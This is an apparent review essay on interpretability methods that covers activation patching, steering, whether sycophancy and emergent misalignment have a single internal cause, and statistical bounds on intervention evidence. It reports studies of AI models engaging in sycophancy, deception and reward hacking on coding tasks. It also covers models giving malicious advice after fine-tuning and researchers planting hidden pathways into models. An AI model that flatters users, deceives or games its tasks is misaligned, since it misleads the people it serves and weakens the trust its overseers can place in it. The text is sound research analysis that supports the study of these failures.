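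Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run in which the input was 5. Copying the third value gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Copying along the direction halfway between the first and second values gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first value differs between the runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second value, which is normally inactive. A researcher who saw only the output might report that this direction stores the input.

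Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task that Sutter and colleagues later used. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along it removed 47 percent of the model's preference for the right name, although replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero should have made no difference, but it reduced the effect to 13.5 percent. They called the result an interpretability illusion.

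Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They applied the same test to the third hidden value in the small network, the direction everyone agreed was genuine. Part of that direction also lies in the null space of the output weights, and without that part the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, then, the genuine direction is an illusion too. They also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues think encourages overfitting.

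The reply is convincing about the test and about how little the GPT-2 result showed. On the GPT-2 result, Makelov and colleagues fairly respond that a component can matter without changing the model's answer by itself if several components contribute to the same signal. Their central claim also holds, because in the small network the patch along the halfway direction controls the output through a value that is 0 on every input. Wu and colleagues prefer to call this a fact about the geometry of the network. That is all it is for someone who only wants to control the output, but someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output would still get the wrong answer from the patch.

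### Edits outside the natural range

In the small network, we can't distinguish such cases from accepted patches by checking whether the network could have reached the edited state by itself. Its natural states have the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) is unnatural, but so is (1, 0, 5), the result of the patch that everyone accepts.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that edits normally move activations outside their natural range. They found this with mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a variant of DAS. The reason is geometric. If the natural states fill a circle, taking one coordinate from a point at the far right and the other from a point at the very top gives a point outside the circle. Combining coordinates this way always gives a point inside the natural range only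 if that range is a box aligned with the coordinates.

They consider a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, as with (1, 0, 5), and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate. They illustrate the pernicious kind with a three-unit network that assigns an input to class A if the units' total score is above zero and to class B otherwise. Each class has two possible states. The researchers add the difference between the class averages to each class B state, as in steering.

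| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B, first state, plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| class B, second state, plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes both class B states to class A, so it is a complete success judged by its output. But the first state changes class through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second changes class through unit 1, which the network uses for class A. The same vector therefore works through different mechanisms depending on the state it is applied to.

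An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only later. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network, along with a context value that normally has to exceed 1 before the network chooses C. After the edit, the network chose C once the value passed 0.75. Someone who tested the edit only at context values below 0.75 would have seen nothing wrong. Such effects matter even to people who care only about control, and ruling them out would require testing every context.

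In other cases, whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. If a team claims only that adding a vector makes replies more formal in the conversations it tested, an unnatural route doesn't make that false. But a claim that the model uses this direction to control how formal its replies are depends on whether the edit works through the route the model normally uses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for a way to detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen could then tell exactly which successful edits had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

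Distance from the natural activations was a poor guide to whether an edit worked by the normal route. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", edits that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than those that used the normal route, probably because triggering the planted pathway took a smaller change.

They instead look downstream, forcing each later neuron to stay within the range it shows in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If most of it does, the edit relied on unnatural activity. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A version designed for such combinations helped in some models but not others.

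Methods that search for an effective edit are especially likely to find these routes. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on a planted pathway. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5 percent. DAS still succeeded in some cases after they barred it from the directions that carried the genuine signal. Most of those successes on the pronoun task came from the planted pathways, with or without the penalty.

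In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30 percent on a grammar task when the researchers kept DAS away from the most prominent directions. They describe these successes only as candidates for the wrong mechanism, since the true mechanism is unknown. The low figure for standard edits also depends on what the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent of those that worked through unusual combinations of normal values.

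## Whether a family of behaviors has one cause

Even an edit that works through the model's normal route changes only the behaviors that depend on the state it edits. One edit could therefore reduce everything people call sycophancy only if those behaviors share a cause.

Suppose a team grades a model's replies for false agreement, unearned praise, backing down under pressure and withholding criticism, then averages the four grades into a trait score. The score might roughly measure one internal state that drives all four behaviors, which psychologists call the reflective reading. Or it might only summarize four behaviors with separate causes, which they call the formative reading. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reflective reading with a set of mediocre thermometers, which rise and fall together because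 temperature drives them all. It illustrates the formative reading with an economic index, which summarizes an economy without driving it. The toy score S = a + p is formative because the team computes it from a and p, and it drives neither.

On the reflective reading, lowering the common cause lowers all four behaviors. On the formative reading, the team could lower the score by removing praise while false agreement stays as common as before, so manipulating the score is ambiguous. Van der Maas and colleagues cite the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict standard that a test measures an attribute only if variation in the attribute causes variation in the test's results. By that standard, a formative score doesn't measure anything beyond its components.

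### The limits of correlation

Researchers usually argue for a common cause from correlations. In the standard model, each behavior Xᵢ depends on a single hidden variable η:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ.

The loading λᵢ is the strength of the dependence, and εᵢ is noise that is independent from one behavior to the next. If every variable has variance 1, the correlation between two behaviors is the product of their loadings, rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6,

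r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024,

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024,

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024.

The products match because each one multiplies all four loadings together. If the products had differed by more than sampling error, the single-cause model would be wrong. For example, if praising users also made an AI model more likely to back down, those two behaviors would correlate too strongly for the products to match.

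But matching products don't establish a common cause. Suppose that 10,000 small influences vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that each behavior is the sum of a random selection of them. The first behavior includes 81 percent of the influences, and the others include 64, 49 and 36 percent. The first two behaviors then share about 5,184 influences. Their standard deviations are 90 and 80, so their correlation is about 5,184 / (90 × 80) = 0.72, as before. The other correlations match as well, although no single influence has much effect on any behavior. Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind for intelligence tests in 1916.

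Van der Maas and colleagues describe another alternative, in which abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. If all the interactions are equally strong, this model implies exactly the same covariances as a common-cause model with equal loadings.

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, adds that the hidden variable may exist and produce the indicators while only the indicators affect the outcome. A good fit between the one-factor model and the data can't rule this out, but there are two ways to test it. An intervention on the hidden variable should change each indicator in proportion to its loading, so in the example above, raising η by one standard deviation should raise the four behaviors by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. The indicators' associations with any later outcome should also be proportional to their loadings.

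Real scales can fail the second test. In a study of 76,362 nurses, those in the top quarter for social integration had a 21 percent lower hazard of coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. The score combined marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services, but only frequent attendance at services was independently associated with the hazard. If the overall association is unconfounded, researchers can still interpret it causally, as the effect of something like Zhu and colleagues' natural macro-intervention on the score. But it doesn't imply that making more friends would lower a person's risk.

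### One factor or several in language models

Factor analyses of language models have produced conflicting results on whether good behavior has a single underlying factor. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, from honesty to accepting shutdown. One weighted combination of the scores, the main component, explained 60.2 percent of the variation among models, and the next explained 7.8 percent. Strategic deception followed the main component almost perfectly (0.963), while self-preservation was nearly unrelated to it (−0.113). They suggest that training a model on one property may therefore improve others.

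Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, got a different result with eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation and fit poorly. Three factors explained 77 percent: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones that looked harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between the two kinds of score.

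The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that penalizes excessive refusal. The grading may explain some of it too. In Petrova and Burden's study, one judge model graded all 37 behaviors, so any feature of a model's style that the judge model tended to score highly could have raised all its scores together.

Even a perfect single factor in such data would only describe differences among models. Van der Maas and colleagues make the same point about people, noting that one factor can account for differences in test scores even if the brain has no single intelligence module. In Petrova and Burden's ranking, two Claude models come first and three Mistral models come last. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that a developer's investment in safety training could explain this pattern, but that investment is not a variable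 inside the model that researchers can change by editing activations. To find out whether behaviors share a cause inside one model, researchers have to intervene on that model.

### Splitting sycophancy

Sycophancy is a likely candidate for splitting into behaviors with separate causes, because people define it by what is wrong with the reply. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, count a reply as sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the reply less truthful, independent or complete. This definition covers false agreement, empty praise and silence about a bad assumption. It doesn't specify how the model produces them, so it gives no reason to expect one mechanism.

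Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether three behaviors have separate mechanisms. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement means repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise means complimenting the user excessively, whatever the answer. They used nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly and reliably when the user expressed no opinion, so that ignorance would not be mistaken for sycophancy.

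They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior at every layer and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The model seems to represent whether a reply agrees with the user in its early layers, and whether the agreement is warranted only in later ones. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

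Steering was also selective. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, in the behavior Vennemeyer and colleagues targeted and in whichever other behavior changed most.

| Model | Direction | Change in target behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
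| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the two kinds of agreement have separate causes. Because of the filter, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered sycophantic agreement upward and genuine agreement downward. If a single tendency to agree controlled both, raising it could only have increased sycophantic agreement and lowering it could only have reduced genuine agreement, so the results would have been just as selective.

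A harder test, on questions about common misconceptions, avoids most of this problem. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8 percent of its replies and correctly agreed with true claims (genuine agreement) in 6.2 percent. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points, about a tenth, and genuine agreement by 0.2 points, about a thirtieth. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These effects are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of agreement have at least partly separate causes.

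The evidence on praise has a different gap, in that it does not rule out an earlier cause shared by praise and agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves added the praise to the example replies, so the replies with and without praise followed the same mix of prompts. Subtracting one group's average from the other's to get the praise direction therefore cancels anything the model computes from the prompt alone. Suppose a model estimates, while reading the prompt, how much the user wants approval, and this estimate makes both praise and agreement more likely. The praise direction would not contain that estimate. The measure of praise is also limited, because the steered model only completed a phrase beginning "you are" with an adjective, which may not reflect how it would compliment users in ordinary replies.

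Other evidence for splitting a family of behaviors also needs care. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text could tell the modes apart with 57.8 percent accuracy, while the internal states were perfectly separable from layer 14 onward. However, this separation may only reflect differences in the situations, and a few hundred points in a space with thousands of dimensions are easy to separate.

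Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples can change several separate behaviors at once. Earlier researchers' success in steering "sycophancy" as a single behavior is therefore no evidence that it has a single cause.

### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from fine-tuning, training an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

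*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect, even though a reward contains much less information than a written example.

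These experiments show that one change in training can have many effects, but they don't yet show that the effects pass through one internal variable, because fine-tuning can alter many weights at once. Wang and colleagues looked for such a variable by running a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single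 feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters from their original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits. This would explain why very different datasets lead to similar misbehavior.

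But ten features passed the test, and their effects differed. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Different datasets also led to different mixtures of misbehavior, and none matched the effect of a single feature. Models that learned to cheat on coding problems scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive.

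*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how fine-tuning moved models along seven persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. One combination of the seven accounted for 67 to 98 percent of the movement, even after a correction for overlap between the directions. A single cause would produce this pattern, but so would training data that pushed several separate traits in a fixed ratio.

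Attempts to block a trait during training give more direct evidence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one team penalized misalignment features, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. When another team penalized movement along a trait direction, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. If a trait can shift between directions, the original direction was only one of its realizers. The paper's own method, which completely removes the relevant part of the activations, still worked after a second pass.

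### Failures to generalize

Emergent misalignment doesn't occur in every model or spread equally to every task. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which argues that one mechanism produces many types of harm, cites a finding that insecure code causes the effect only in coding versions of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread easily to new subjects when the task, such as tutoring, stayed the same, but much less when the task changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle, and suggests that it may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests.

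Harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), models gave misaligned answers in 5.88 percent of coherent replies after training on aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52 percent after training on preferences for toilet humor. An earlier study found a rate of 4.01 percent after training on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore poor evidence that training has strengthened a malicious character.

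Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the separate behaviors directly. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tracked eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

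The average was 0.233 after training on bad answers and −0.023 after training on good ones. A single component explained 77.5 percent of the variation in these changes, with all eight behaviors moving in the same direction.

This result has the same limitation as the factor analyses, so it is weaker evidence for one cause than it looks. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before the calculation, so the remaining variation was among models. The component mostly reflects that some models change more than others in every respect. Ministral-3-14B had an average score of 0.565, and Qwen3.8-27B had 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model may have barely changed because their training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. A difference like that would affect all eight behaviors together even if each had its own cause.

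The data also contain clear cases in which the behaviors do not change together. Most studies summarize misalignment by the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

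### Telling the structures apart

Two behaviors, such as false agreement and praise, could arise in three ways. One internal state might drive both all the way to the output. Each behavior might have its own cause. Or one early state might drive two later states, its outlets, each of which drives one behavior. The table shows what researchers should find in each case.

| Test | One cause | Separate causes | One cause, separate outlets |
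|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an early layer, after any shared state has formed | both change, in a fixed ratio | either can change alone | both change, in a fixed ratio |
| Edit a late layer | both change, in a fixed ratio | either can change alone | either can change alone |
| Hold the suspected shared state fixed while prompts vary | the behaviors stop varying together | the behaviors still vary together, if they did before | the behaviors stop varying together |

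A vector that changes both agreement and praise may mix two separate causes, so its effects don't show that the behaviors share one. Suppose that both behaviors depend on a layer's state h only through one quantity u(h), so that agreement is f(u) and praise is g(u). A small edit that changes u by Δu then changes agreement by about f′(u)Δu and praise by about g′(u)Δu. On a given prompt, the ratio of these changes is about f′(u)/g′(u) for every such edit, whatever its direction. A researcher can therefore test for separate causes by trying to split the vector into parts that each change only one behavior. If that works, the behaviors have separate causes at that layer, though they may still share one earlier.

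The sycophancy results so far fit both structures in which late edits can change one behavior alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering began to work only around layer 20, so it gives little information about earlier states. A better test would vary something in the prompt that might encourage both praise and false agreement, such as how anxious the user seems. If both increased, researchers could look for an early state that accounts for both increases, then hold it fixed and see whether the increases disappear.

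Emergent misalignment doesn't fit any of the three structures neatly. The "toxic persona" feature affects several behaviors, which suggests that they don't each have a separate cause, but other features produce misbehavior that this one doesn't. The family probably has several overlapping causes, each producing some of the behaviors. To test for a single cause, researchers could hold one candidate feature at its original level while fine-tuning a model on bad advice, then measure each behavior separately. If illegal recommendations stayed rare but deception still increased, the feature would be a cause of the illegal recommendations, and the deception would need another explanation.

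## How much intervention evidence a claim needs

An experiment that holds a feature fixed and measures each behavior gives averages over many prompts, and often over several ways of making the edit. Whether the feature has a determinate effect depends on how much individual results differ from those averages, so a team has to measure that variation as well as the averages.

### The average and the worst realizer

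Suppose several realizers r can give a macro-variable the value x. Let e(r) be the average change in the outcome, over a fixed set of prompts, when someone sets the variable to x by producing r. If w(r) is the share of cases in which r occurs, the average effect is

ē = Σ w(r) e(r).

The standard deviation of e(r), computed with the same weights, measures the spread. An effect is determinate only if the gap between the largest and smallest e(r) stays within the stated tolerance, which a small standard deviation does not guarantee.

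Suppose there are 100 equally common ways, or realizers, of switching off a model's tendency to echo false claims. Ninety-five of them lower the rate of false agreement by 0.9, and the other five have no effect on it. The average effect is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, the same as if all 100 lowered the rate by 0.855. But here the standard deviation is about 0.20, and the gap between best and worst is 0.9. A team that tests ten realizers at random has a 58 percent chance of missing all five that fail, and it would have to test 45 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

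Effects also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 Small on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. They also searched for the set of connections behind a behavior, each time on a different random resample of the same data. Across three models and three tasks, two such sets shared on average only 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either.

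An edit's average effect can be zero even when the edit changes the outcome on every prompt. This happens if it raises the outcome by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some minimum size. In this example, coverage is 100 percent if the minimum is below 0.5.

### What a run of successes supports

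If an edit fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.01. So 300 trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate. The bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This bound applies only to the distribution the team sampled. If all 300 trials used one realizer, they give no information about the others. If the trials were ten paraphrases each of 30 questions, and the paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 percent.

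The test can also miss a single bad realizer in 1,000, like the exceptional state in the discussion of causal emergence. Three hundred random draws will miss it 74 percent of the time. The 1 percent bound still holds for random draws, but not for an edit or an attacker's prompt that produces that realizer every time.

### Choosing the edit after seeing the results

Researchers who try many edits and keep the best, as Robertson and colleagues did with layers and strengths, tend to overestimate how well the winner works, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a team tests 20 directions on 100 prompts each, and every direction has a true success rate of 60 percent. The best of the 20 will appear to succeed about 69 percent of the time. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval around its score will miss the true rate about 40 percent of the time instead of 5, because the calculation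 assumes the direction wasn't chosen for its high score. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that selected winners often do worse in later experiments than their first estimates suggest.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error in a language model with random weights, where some activation patterns correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

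The simplest remedy is to choose the edit on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. To use the same data for both, the team can divide the permitted error rate by the number of edits it tried. With 20 edits and a total error rate of 5 percent, each edit's confidence interval must have an error rate of 0.25 percent.

### Bounds that allow early stopping

Checking results during an experiment and stopping when they look good is also a form of selection. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a method that permits this kind of stopping. The method estimates the mean of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and of edits. The score might record whether a network and a simpler model agree after matching edits, or how much of a behavior an edit restores.

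If the team fixes the number of trials n in advance, the true mean lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 300 trials and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.078. To allow repeated checking, the method needs a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true mean at once with 95 percent probability. The simplest construction divides the 5 percent error allowance among all possible sample sizes, which widens the margin at 300 trials to 0.16.

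A tighter construction imagines a gambler for every possible value m of the mean. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each trial, on whether the next score Y will be above or below m. After n trials the gambler has

K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where λ is the size and direction of each bet. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The interval contains every m whose gambler has less than 20. When the scores vary little, gamblers who bet against wrong values get rich quickly, so the interval shrinks quickly.

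The betting method needed far fewer trials in the paper's experiments. One experiment compared a small network that classifies handwritten digits with a version that had half the units in one layer removed. With probability 0.1, the test replaced each remaining unit's value with its value on another image. The two networks agreed 99 percent of the time, and the betting method certified at least 90 percent agreement after 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the replacement probability was 0.5, agreement fell to 69 percent. Whether the simplification was faithful therefore depended on which edits the claim covered.

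In the paper's GPT-2 Small experiments on the indirect-object task, restoring any of the tested sets of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96 to 97 percent of the model's normal preference for the right name. The betting method certified at least 95 percent recovery for the largest set after 357 trials.

The method also lets a team concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail. If the team samples a kind of edit four times as often as the stated distribution calls for, each result from that kind of edit counts a quarter as much, so the estimate still refers to the original distribution. In the paper's direct comparisons, however, plain random sampling had the lowest median number of trials, both to certify a good simplification and to rule out a bad one.

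The guarantee assumes that inputs are drawn independently from the stated distribution and that scores fall within a fixed range. Researchers can clip scores that fall outside the range, but this can hide harm. If an edit scores 1 on 90 percent of prompts and −5 on the rest, the true mean is 0.4, but clipping the scores to between 0 and 1 raises it to 0.9. According to the paper, the method also can't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest.

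The certificate's main limitation for grouped variables is that it covers an average. With enough trials, a team would certify an average effect above 0.8 for the variable with five useless realizers. The team could certify each realizer separately, but this takes many more trials. By the fixed-sample formula, estimating one average to within 0.05 takes 738 trials. Estimating 100 realizers' effects that precisely, with the error allowance divided among them, takes about 1,660 trials each, or 166,000 in total. The betting method would take fewer trials in both cases.

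### Which claims need which evidence

More trials make an estimate more precise, but they can't turn one kind of evidence into another. Joshi and colleagues distinguish predicting refusal from changing it. This distinction comes from Pearl's causal ladder, which also has a third rung for what would have happened in a particular case. The table applies all three rungs to false agreement.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
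|---|---|---|
| This layer's activations predict false agreement. | Observational: a probe predicts it in new conversations. | Whether later layers use the information |
| Setting this direction lowers false agreement. | Interventional: the rate falls when researchers set it. | Untested realizers and prompts |
| The model would have answered this prompt correctly with the direction off. | Counterfactual: the answer to the same prompt, with everything else held fixed. | Other prompts |

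Researchers can check a counterfactual claim about a precisely described edit to a deterministic network by rerunning the same prompt with the edit. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims very hard to verify, which seems too pessimistic for claims of this kind. Claims about a grouped variable are still hard to verify, because a question like "Would the model have answered correctly if it had been less sycophantic?" doesn't specify which realizer to use or what to hold fixed.

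Testing both activation and removal also distinguishes sufficiency from necessity. When components can compensate for one another, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three features did, activating one may be enough to cause a behavior even though removing it alone changes nothing. A team that only activates components might therefore mistake the first one that causes the behavior for the whole mechanism.

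In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than false findings.

### Carrying a finding to new prompts or models

An effect carries over to new prompts if whatever changed doesn't alter how the edit works. In the simplest case, the effect depends only on the type of prompt, and only the mix of types has changed. Suppose an edit lowers false agreement by 0.9 in short conversations and 0.2 in long ones. If 80 percent of the test conversations are short, the average reduction is 0.76. If only 30 percent of real conversations are short, researchers can reweight the two effects and expect a reduction of 0.41. This works only if the test set included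 both types and the effect within each type stays the same.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, found an intervention whose effect changed with the labels on the answer options. In Gemma-2-2B, they located a few directions that seemed to hold the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Copying the values along these directions from a "donor" question should make the model choose the option in the same position as the donor's correct option. This worked every time when both questions used lowercase letters as labels. It worked 92 to 96 percent of the time when only the donor used digits, but 45 to 49 percent of the time when only the receiving question did. The model answered 95 percent of digit-labeled questions correctly, so it could do the task with digits but apparently didn't rely on those directions alone.

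A new model is a bigger change than a new set of prompts. Further training can alter the weights that give an edit its effect, and reweighting the old results can't correct for that. A team has to repeat the edits on the new model unless it has independent evidence that the relevant computation is unchanged.

### What localization benchmarks measure

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with two tracks. In the first, methods select the components responsible for a behavior and are scored by how well the model still does the task when every other component takes its activations from a different input. In the second, methods try to locate a particular causal variable and are scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best on the second track, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

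The table gives the IIA that Muratore and Mathis report for three variables in Llama-3.1-8B. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer.

| What the method swaps | Option position, simple questions | Option position, science questions | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| The whole state | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |
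| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| DAS directions | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Muratore and Mathis's directions | 80 (91) | 80 (92) | 52 (64) |

The main advantage of Muratore and Mathis's method is that it doesn't need the correct answer for each swap. With the same data and amount of training, it performs about as well as DAS. The best-layer scores are probably somewhat too high, because they were selected as the highest across many layers.

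In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, methods that add nonlinear steps to DAS scored higher still. In the same model, they raised average IIA on questions about cities from 58–75 percent to 70–84 percent. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues caution in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that even linear methods can inflate their results. It compares the effect of each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the answer by +3 and the rest by −2, copying everything moves it by only +1. A method that rewards the largest effect will pick the part that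 gives +3.

In one typical case, a DAS direction moved the output further than copying the whole state did, on all 100 test pairs. Because this inflated effect is repeatable, testing on fresh prompts doesn't expose it. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing its own, which removed most of the excess just before the output. Inside six models, copying the whole state had no clear positive effect at 4,630 places, but DAS found a direction with a clear effect at 4,300 of them.

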